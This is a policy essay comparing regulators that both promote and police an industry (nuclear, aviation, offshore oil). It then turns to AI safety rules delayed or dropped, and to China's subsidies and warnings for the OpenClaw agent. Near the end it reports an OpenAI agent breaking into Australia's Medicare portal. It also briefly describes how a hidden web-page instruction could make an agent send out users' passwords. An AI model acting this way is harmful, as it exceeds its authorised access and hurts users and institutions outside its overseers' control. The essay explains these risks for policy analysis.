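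In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner money. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so separating promotion from safety had not stopped its officials from worrying about a company's costs.

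### The aviation agency and the 737 MAX

The FAA had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe from its founding in 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and the transportation secretary asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate, according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*

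The fire began in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector. After an earlier fire in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended detectors in such holds, but the FAA decided that they would cost too much. The board, which investigates accidents, has been fully independent since 1975, but it cannot make rules, so the FAA was free to reject its advice. Most AI safety institutes also lack the power to enforce their advice, so making them independent would not prevent this kind of failure.

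Congress responded to the crash with the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and removed some of its promotional duties. But the House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. They also kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aviation, adding safety beside it, and the FAA kept the same staff and chief.

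The Boeing 737 MAX is therefore a test of rewording an agency's mandate rather than splitting the agency. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. False readings from that sensor led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work, and Boeing staff hid from the FAA how much more powerful they had made the software. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union did.

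The FAA's old duty to promote aviation does not explain this failure well. The agency relied on Boeing's engineers partly because it had too few of its own. Congress had also encouraged it to delegate more work, in a law signed weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them. These changes address the pressure company managers can put on engineers, which splitting the FAA would not have affected.

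### Do agencies with one job perform better?

Cases like these are a biased sample, because people rarely examine an agency's structure except after a disaster. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan looked for a pattern across the American government. He first did the quantitative analysis in a 2012 dissertation of the same title.

Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office rated nearly every federal programme. Carrigan took the part of each rating that measured whether the programme met its goals. He combined these results for 1,062 programmes into one score for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

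| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

After he adjusted for budgets and political leanings, mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest. The gap was the same when he compared agencies within the same department, so badly run departments alone do not explain it.

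Carrigan found that mixed agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at their other work, averaging 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the others. This doesn't fit the usual complaint that an agency with a dual mandate sacrifices regulation to its other work, since the other work should then go well. He also tested whether confusion about goals was to blame. In a staff survey, people at mixed agencies were less likely to say that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this accounted for only about 14 percent of the performance gap. Carrigan suspects that part of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work.

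The scores are a rough guide to safety, because budget officials judged whether programmes met their goals, and a programme could meet its goals without preventing an accident. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. Carrigan's "mixed" group also includes agencies that combine regulation with grants or research, a mix that creates less conflict than promoting the industry they regulate. Congress does not combine duties at random, and if it tends to combine those that are hard to separate, the agencies might score badly under any structure.

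### Deepwater Horizon

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior. The MMS leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would divide the agency into three because its missions conflicted.

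Government investigators had found that staff in one of the agency's offices accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. Several of the agency's scientists complained that managers gave too little weight to environmental risks when leasing the seabed. Critics argued that an agency that earns money from oil will not want to stop drilling.

Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue weakened safety regulation, for several reasons.

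- The two groups had little contact. In 2008, 69 percent of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana, while 56 percent of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado. They had trouble even sharing data on how much oil companies produced.
- They competed for money. Before 1997, in years when the revenue division's budget was $1 million higher, the offshore division's was about $2 million lower. This is a correlation in a short series of budgets, but it does not suggest that they were working together to maximise revenue.
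- Congress let the agency keep some of the rent that companies paid, but only up to an amount that Congress set in advance. The rent came from areas that were not yet producing oil. Approving wells quickly would have reduced this income, so the arrangement gave the agency, if anything, a reason to be strict.
- For most of the agency's life, it was the revenue work that auditors and Congress criticised. If the agency had been neglecting safety to collect more money, the revenue work should have gone better.

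The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because one closely integrated division did both. Carrigan accepts this, but argues that safety lost out to leasing because Congress, presidents and the public wanted more oil. In 1995 Congress cut the government's share of the revenue from deep-water wells to encourage drilling. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. It increased the budget for leasing faster than the budget for regulation, and held no hearings on offshore safety regulation for years. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians, and Carrigan expects they would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted them.

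Carrigan's explanation weakens the case for structural separation and strengthens the concern about adoption targets. The order to lease eight million acres in a year resembles an adoption target because elected politicians set it, with a number and a deadline. If this kind of pressure weakened safety regulation, moving the regulators to a separate agency would not have removed it. But separate regulators might have done better than Carrigan suggests. They could have objected to a lease sale in their own name, and Congress would have had to overrule them openly. Carrigan allows that a split could help if it protected officials from political pressure.

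### What followed the offshore split

By October 2011, three bodies had replaced the MMS. One collected revenue, one leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement regulated safety. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 the bureau had made its environmental staff report to headquarters so that regional managers could not overrule them, but in 2015 it reversed this without explaining why.

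The bureau issued the missing policies in 2017 and 2018, and GAO later found that it had met all the criteria for the restructuring, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. The bureau therefore took at least six years to write basic procedures, which the split alone had not produced.

The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) lists the creation of a bureau with "a singular focus on safety" among the strong improvements since the spill. It also lists new rules for controlling wells, mandatory safety management systems and better equipment, so the effect of the split is hard to isolate. Trends in serious incidents were inconclusive, partly because they are rare.

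On 10 July 2026 the government merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. In the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Secretary Doug Burgum cites duplicated management and computer systems, and says the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance". He keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, Burgum has kept the wrong function separate, because leasing was a more dangerous conflict than revenue collection.

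Burgum argues that reviews blamed the spill mainly on the companies, not on how the MMS was organised. The companies did make the fatal mistakes on the rig, but the presidential commission also found serious weaknesses in the MMS's oversight. Former investigators have warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

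The merger has a respectable argument behind it. Before 1982 two agencies shared responsibility for offshore oil, and they duplicated each other's work, neglected some tasks and fought over jurisdiction. The government created the MMS to solve those problems. Burgum has kept the existing safety rules and ordered the new agency's director to report within a year on improvements to inspections. The merger is too recent to have a safety record.

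### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy and industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 the agency tried to build public support for nuclear power by asking an electric company to find local people who would ask favourable questions at a public meeting about one of the company's reactors.

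On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster "man-made". It found that the regulator and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but that the owner had not prepared for one. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, so the ministry's promotional goals were not the only problem.

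In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority required existing reactors as well as new ones to meet much tougher earthquake and tsunami standards.

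Japan is the strongest of the four cases for separation, because its new regulator blocked reactors despite a national target for nuclear power. In 2015 the government set a target for nuclear power to supply 20 to 22 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. In the 2023 financial year it supplied 8.5 percent. In 2021 the regulator barred the owner of the largest plant from running it because of security failures, and the ban lasted more than two years. In 2024 the regulator rejected a reactor for the first time, because there might be an active fault beneath it. Court rulings and local opposition also kept reactors closed, so the regulator is only one reason that Japan is behind its target.

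In 2023 parliament moved the decision on how long a reactor may run from the regulator to the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, by putting the limit under the ministry's electricity law. The regulator will still inspect old reactors. Owners may now leave out years when a reactor was shut for safety reviews, so it can run for more than 60 years after it first started. The regulator's officials had privately discussed the change with the ministry before the commissioners considered it. The commissioners approved it by four votes to one. The dissenter said the change did not improve safety, and a colleague who voted for it complained that an outside deadline had rushed them.

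### A separated regulator with deadlines

Critics of the American NRC complain that separation made it too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody built. Only two of the power reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have gone into commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for review. Delay can also cause deaths if a coal plant keeps polluting the air because its replacement is waiting for a licence.

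Slow licensing is only part of the explanation. In 2012 the NRC licensed four large reactors in Georgia and South Carolina. The owners of the South Carolina pair abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and the Georgia pair cost more than twice the original estimate. Other companies got licences and never started building. NuScale won approval for its design, but its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because of rising costs.

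In July 2024 President Joe Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which had passed the Senate 88 to 2. It lowers fees for companies licensing advanced reactors and sets a 25-month limit for reviewing some applications to build an already approved design at an existing nuclear site. Congress also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it will regulate efficiently and avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. The mission now includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. This moves the agency some way back towards the AEC's combination of roles, though it does not give the NRC a duty to promote the technology.

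President Donald Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. He also set a goal to increase nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050, which would take roughly 270 more reactors the size of the new ones in Georgia. The order told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk.

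The order caps the hourly fees that the NRC may charge for a review, so the agency may have to continue a late review without payment. The FDA also faces consequences for missing its review deadlines. But the NRC's deadlines come with a national target for nuclear power, and rejecting an application does not help meet it. An AI evaluator could face both pressures if a government promised faster safety reviews and wider use of AI.

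Reviews began getting faster before the order. In November 2024 the NRC gave Kairos Power permission to build two test reactors, about 14 months after accepting its application. It approved a second NuScale design six days after Trump signed the order, when the work was already done. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, after 18 months instead of the planned 27. The deadlines may have helped with the TerraPower evaluation, but the NRC had already shown that it could speed up without them.

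Trump has also reduced the NRC's independence. In June 2025 he dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason. The NRC is still a separate agency, but its leaders now know that the president who set the capacity target may remove them.

Some new reactors will bypass the NRC. On the day of the NRC order, Trump told the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, to approve a group of test reactors itself. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without telling the public, and had cut hundreds of pages. For these reactors, the government has undone the 1974 separation, because one department both promotes them and decides whether they are safe.

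No new power reactor that the NRC has reviewed under the 18-month deadline is running yet. The first evidence of whether the faster reviews missed anything will come from construction inspections and operating licence applications, several years before anyone could compare accident records.

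## AI safety rules delayed, dropped or declined

President Trump's order to the NRC set deadlines for safety reviews alongside a target for nuclear capacity. Governments have seldom documented such a clear link between AI adoption targets and safety evaluation. Premise 4 is that safety evaluation of AI has suffered. The easiest damage to find is a rule that a government postponed, dropped or refused to make, but the government's reason is harder to establish.

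The table grades five such decisions. "Documented" means officials cited an adoption target when arguing to weaken a rule. "Plausible" means a target existed and the timing fits, but other causes could explain the decision. "Not shown" means nothing connects the decision to a target. Britain and Australia have no numerical target.

| Rule | What changed | Main reason officials gave | Pressure from an adoption target |
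|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Technical standards and national authorities were late | Plausible |
| EU duty on firms to ensure staff understand AI | Weakened | It cost too much and did not work | Documented, in one cost estimate |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No fines for at least a year | Firms needed time to adjust | Plausible, but weak |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models in Britain | Declined | Britain could lose access to foreign models | Not shown |
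| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Dropped | Existing laws were a good enough basis | Not shown |

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, including software for hiring and lending, to control the quality of the training data, document how the systems work, let people oversee them and make them robust. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into medical devices and other products that other EU safety laws cover.

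The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that both the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were late. The standards matter because the Act uses general terms. A firm that sells hiring software must look for harmful bias, but the Act does not specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. A standard can settle these questions, and a firm that follows it can presume it has complied. Without one, each firm has to guess what the Act requires, and each authority may judge the guesses differently.

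The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that missing standards would raise firms' costs by 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million a year. The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary scheme to prepare for the Act. Two-fifths of them gave no figure, and Commission officials seem to have counted these as expecting no increase, which makes the estimate cautious. But firms that want a delay have a reason to exaggerate their costs. The officials' table of savings also leaves out the harm that unchecked systems might do to people in the meantime.

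The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once the standards and other aids were ready, and no later than December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The European Parliament and the member states turned those deadlines into fixed start dates, so the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early. Fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around, but they weaken the claim that the delay is only as long as the missing standards require.

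The Commission also did no full impact assessment. In its proposal, reproduced in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025) from the Estonian Government Office (Riigikantselei), the Commission calls the changes technical and argues that there were no options worth comparing. It could have postponed only the duties that depend on a standard. A firm can document how its system works, or appoint someone to oversee it, before engineers agree on how to measure accuracy.

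The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a grace period exempts systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launched a hiring tool shortly before the cut-off could sell it to private employers for years without the required checks. Faster uptake makes this worse, because more systems will be in use before the duties begin. The effect may be modest for software that companies update often, because a significant change ends the exemption.

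### How far the Commission relied on uptake

The Commission mentions AI uptake in its proposal, but not as the reason for the delay. It lists promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the existing policies that the proposal fits, and the European Parliament repeats this in its official summary. The phrase is not evidence of new pressure, because the original AI Act of 2024 has the same aim alongside protecting health, safety and rights. To explain the postponement, the Commission cites missing standards and authorities, higher costs and slower innovation. The two paragraphs of the final law that justify the delay do not mention uptake.

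The EU's adoption target does appear in the case for weakening another duty. The Act had required companies that sell or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The Commission thought this duty was costly and ineffective, and proposed that it and the member states should have a duty to encourage training instead. Officials guessed that the old duty cost the average firm using AI €1,000 a year, or about €223 million in total, which was more than half of all the savings they expected from the AI proposal. If the EU met its target of "75% of enterprises using AI in 2030", they said, removing the duty could save €1.24 billion.

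That figure is €1,000 multiplied by 75 percent of the EU's 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees. The calculation wrongly treats the target as one for AI alone. It also leaves out the benefit of training. If more than five times as many firms use AI, more than five times as many need staff who know how it fails, so the benefit should grow along with the cost.

This is the clearest written link between an adoption target and a weaker safety rule in any of the four places, but the link is slight. The officials used the target to show how large the savings could become, and their main argument did not depend on it. The rule also covers staff training rather than safety evaluation, although untrained workers are less likely to notice and report a faulty system. The lawmakers weakened the rule less than the Commission wanted. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's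 understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

### Lobbying, trade and competitiveness

Companies campaigned for a delay. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, writes in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. It published detailed recommendations that June, five months before the Commission's proposal. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, called the Commission's approach "deregulate to accelerate" in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

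The United States was also threatening tariffs over foreign digital rules in 2025. The Commission did not give this as a reason for the delay, but it probably would not have wanted to admit it if it had been one.

Competitiveness is the political motive the Commission states most openly. Its staff begin their paper with Mario Draghi's complaint, in his 2024 report on the European economy, that accumulated rules have sometimes made Europe less competitive. They also cite repeated calls from heads of government for simpler laws. Adoption is part of this agenda, but a government could want lighter rules for its AI companies without caring how many other firms used AI.

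The order of events also suggests that the target was not the main cause of the delay. The EU set its 75 percent target in 2022 and passed the AI Act in 2024, so the target did not stop lawmakers from adopting a strict law. By 2025 the standards were late and European leaders were more worried about competitiveness. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, less than five months before the duties were due to start (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The target may have made a delay easier to accept, but the late standards explain more of it.

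### What the same law tightened

The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. A company that sells an image generator therefore has good reason to test whether users can get around its safeguards.

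The AI Office also gained powers. It will supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the office to act on a system it supervises, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it declines. This partly corrects a weakness, since the office could otherwise leave a case unopened without explanation. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the office's new work would require 53 full-time staff.

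The lawmakers rejected one of the Commission's smaller cuts. Some companies sell AI for a high-risk area but judge that their system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to register their systems. This would have saved them about €148,500 a year in total, but the authorities would have lost a list of firms that had exempted themselves. The final law keeps registration but shortens the form.

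More firms are now allowed to use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to check AI systems for bias under strict conditions, which removes a legal obstacle to good testing. Although the high-risk duties are weaker for now, some other parts of evaluation in the EU are stronger, so the overall effect on safety is less clear than the delay alone would suggest.

The law takes AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime and instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate rules for machines by August 2028. Whether factory workers lose protection depends on how closely the new requirements follow the old ones.

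### South Korea's grace period

South Korea kept the safety duties in its AI Basic Act in force but postponed the penalties. The Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies that offer it must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and have people supervise it. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

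The science ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year and to investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as a death. It argued that companies needed time to adjust, and start-ups in particular had complained that they were not ready.

The finance minister had announced the 40 percent adoption target for manufacturers only a few months earlier, so the timing is consistent with pressure from the target, but other evidence fits that explanation less well. Parliament passed the Act, with its low maximum fine, in December 2024, before the target. Most of the manufacturers that the target counts also had little reason to fear the law. A factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts is not in a high-impact field, so suspending the fines would hardly affect its decision to adopt AI. Governments also often give companies time to adapt to a new law, even without an adoption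 target.

The limit on investigations probably matters more than the missing fines. The maximum fine of about $20,000 would matter little to a large company, but without an investigation, nobody outside the company will know whether its risk assessment is any good. Still, a Korean company that ignores its duties is already breaking the law, unlike an EU company that sells an unchecked hiring tool before December 2027.

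### Britain's refusal to make testing compulsory

Britain has no law on advanced AI. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to do so. By late 2026, the main dispute was whether to require companies to submit new models for independent testing before release, which they now do voluntarily.

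In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The MPs list ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model or to stop a release.

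On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement. She compared it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She contrasted the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with the institute's £80 million.

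Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty the next day. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone. Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

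The fear of losing access is about both safety and adoption. Britain would know less about the dangers of new models if companies stopped showing them to the institute. If companies stopped selling them in Britain, hospitals and businesses could not use them, and the country would struggle to become the fastest AI adopter in the G7. Reynolds also thinks Britain needs advanced models to defend itself against the risks they create, so losing the ability to buy them would not be a purely economic harm.

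His argument is strongest against a British law meant to slow AI down worldwide, because the leading developers are in the United States and China and could ignore it. It is weaker against a rule for models sold in Britain. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for those. A company would have to decide whether British sales were worth the cost of the test. If the institute went on testing models as it does now, the rule would add little to companies' costs, but they would risk the government blocking a model that failed. They might release models in Britain later than elsewhere to avoid that risk.

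The White House's intervention in September 2026 showed that voluntary testing does not secure access either, but it also supports Reynolds's concern about losing American goodwill.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave different reasons for declining to legislate. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that training a leading language model there is already illegal under its copyright law. John Buyers, a lawyer, replied that Narayan had overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Neither of Narayan's reasons applies to a model that a company trains abroad and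 sells in Britain.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, Narayan (2026) compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that new institutions matter as well as new laws, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The comparison also supports his critics, because the law that created the inspectors gave them a right to enter the mills, while the institute has no right to inspect a model.

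Prime Minister Burnham wants an international agreement on AI regulation before a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he aims for a deal among the G20 countries in November 2027 and has set no timetable for the bill. He accepts that some safeguards may be necessary sooner.

However, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October his government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. Ministers could choose when to use this power, whereas the critics want a duty that applies to every advanced model. Still, the clause is hard to reconcile with the view that any British law would drive the companies away.

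In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a member of the House of Lords claimed that "the UK fears impeding growth". That is an opponent's account of the government's motive. Narayan rejects the idea behind it, and told a committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that adoption and safety should go together. Byrne's committee also wants AI to spread through the economy, and argues that people will not adopt it unless they trust it. Ministers and their critics both appeal to adoption, so the refusal to legislate is weak evidence that an adoption goal was the cause.

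### Australia's dropped guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies would have had to test their systems before release, monitor them afterwards and show that they had met the requirements. The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not include the guardrails and relied instead on existing laws, industry regulators and the new AI Safety Institute.

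The Australian Government says it will build on existing law, which it will keep reviewing and adapting. This is reasonable if the law already covers most harms. For example, an employer who uses biased software to reject women can break discrimination law even without an AI act. But discrimination law helps people after they have been harmed, while the guardrails would have required a check beforehand.

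Economic advice and a change of minister could explain the decision. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. Ed Husic, the minister who proposed them, had lost his post in May.

The government also wanted investment. It reports in its plan that companies had announced data-centre projects that could grow to more than A$100 billion, and it describes its role partly as creating the right conditions to attract money. The possible sources it names for measuring the plan's success have a similar emphasis. They are the national statistics bureau, reports on jobs and skills, and two publications on AI adoption and the AI industry, and they do not include a register of AI accidents.

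Australia and Britain held back from binding AI rules even though they had no adoption target, while the EU and South Korea had targets and still brought AI safety laws into force. Four cases are too few to show that targets make no difference, but one would expect the opposite pattern if targets were the main obstacle to safety law.

### Incidents and targets

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government, which had earlier dropped its AI guardrails, was planning tougher action.

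The guardrails would have required testing and monitoring, but they might not have prevented the breach, because testers can miss what an agent will do outside the laboratory. The breach changed the politics because it had a known culprit and a victim that ministers could not ignore. A biased hiring tool may harm more people, but applicants don't know why they were rejected, so no one demands a crackdown.

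In the EU's Omnibus, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images because these systems were already in widespread use and their victims could see the harm. They postponed the checks on hiring and lending software, whose harms are harder to see, in the same law.

Incidents do not always lead to new rules, however. Breese reports that pressure on British ministers grew after AI agents attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, but Reynolds rejected compulsory testing two months later. Australia's crackdown is still only a plan. Congress took three years after the withdrawal of Vioxx to give the FDA stronger powers, and if Australia takes as long, its voters and ministers may be worrying about something else by then.

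An incident also tends to produce rules against what just went wrong. Australia could respond to the Medicare breach by restricting AI agents and still leave hiring software unchecked. An adoption target discourages rules more slowly, because ministers have to report progress on it every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

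## Government AI rollouts and the checks made before them

Officials install AI in government offices, hospitals and the armed forces, and pay firms to use it. If pressured to show results, they can skip a test without a change in the law. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread through China in early 2026. Some parts of the Chinese state subsidised it while others warned against it.

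### What OpenClaw does

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as free software that anyone can modify. Once installed on a computer and connected to a language model, it can answer emails, manage a calendar and book hotels, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Users can also add "skills", small programs written by other people. Chinese users called running the software "raising a lobster" because its logo is a lobster. In mid-March the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*.

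An AI agent can act on a misunderstood request, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. The agent OpenClaw can read private files, send messages to the outside world and open web pages that anyone could have written. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page. If the agent opens the page during an ordinary task, it may mistake the hidden text for an order and send the attacker the user's passwords.

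### The subsidies

On 7 March 2026 Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a draft of ten measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", whose founders rely on AI instead of staff. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six such packages within a week and concluded that districts were competing over how many agents ran on their territory and how much computing power the agents used.

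| District | Main offers | Security conditions in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 40% of the cost of buying or building agents, up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) per firm a year; up to 4 million for a model project; up to 10 million in equity | None |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | Up to 5 million yuan for key technology such as robots and automated inspection; up to 1 million for platforms that install OpenClaw free | Certification that it works with Chinese technology; minimum permissions; no access to sensitive data; regular attack drills |
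| Changshu | Up to 3 million yuan for platforms that install OpenClaw free; up to 1 million for projects serving manufacturers | No requirement, but support for firms that certify agents' security |

Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan, including vouchers for computing power.

Longgang District Government's draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* would let a firm that spent 5 million yuan on agents get 2 million back. Its criteria for choosing model projects include technical innovation, marketing, results and potential for growth, but not safety. Longgang was also recruiting people to try a storage device with OpenClaw already installed, which it marketed as keeping data on the user's own network, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China’s Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing’s security concerns*. Keeping data on that network protects privacy,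 but it would not stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious web page.

Wuxi's draft shows that a district could compete to promote OpenClaw and still set conditions. It would require cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw to give it only the permissions it needs, according to Xinhua's round-up of local measures. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) reports that the largest grants were for technology such as robots and smart inspection. The Chinese news site Huanqiu later carried an official warning to manufacturers that OpenClaw's flawed permission controls could lead it to ignore an operator's commands, issue wrong ones and cause an accident.

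### The warnings

The industry ministry's vulnerability database had warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw in early February, a month before Longgang's draft.

| Date in 2026 | Promotion | Warning or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | | Industry ministry's database warns of cyberattacks and data leaks |
| 7 March | Longgang publishes its draft | |
| 9 March | Wuxi publishes its draft | |
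| 10 March | | National cyber emergency centre issues an alert |
| 11 March | State supercomputing platform offers each user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that AI services charge for | Industry ministry's database publishes detailed advice |
| 13 March | | Police ministry's information security centre warns that many copies are exposed to the internet |
| 14 March | Longgang hosts an OpenClaw conference with free installation | |
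| 22 March | | Emergency centre and an industry association publish guidelines |

The emergency centre objected to OpenClaw's weak default settings. Liao and Chen (2026) report in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that it also warned of malicious plug-ins and of agents deleting important emails by mistake. On 11 March, the industry ministry's database advised organisations to test agents thoroughly before using them and to keep unapproved ones off internal networks. The guidelines of 22 March advised people not to install OpenClaw on their everyday work computers, according to Cui (2026) in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

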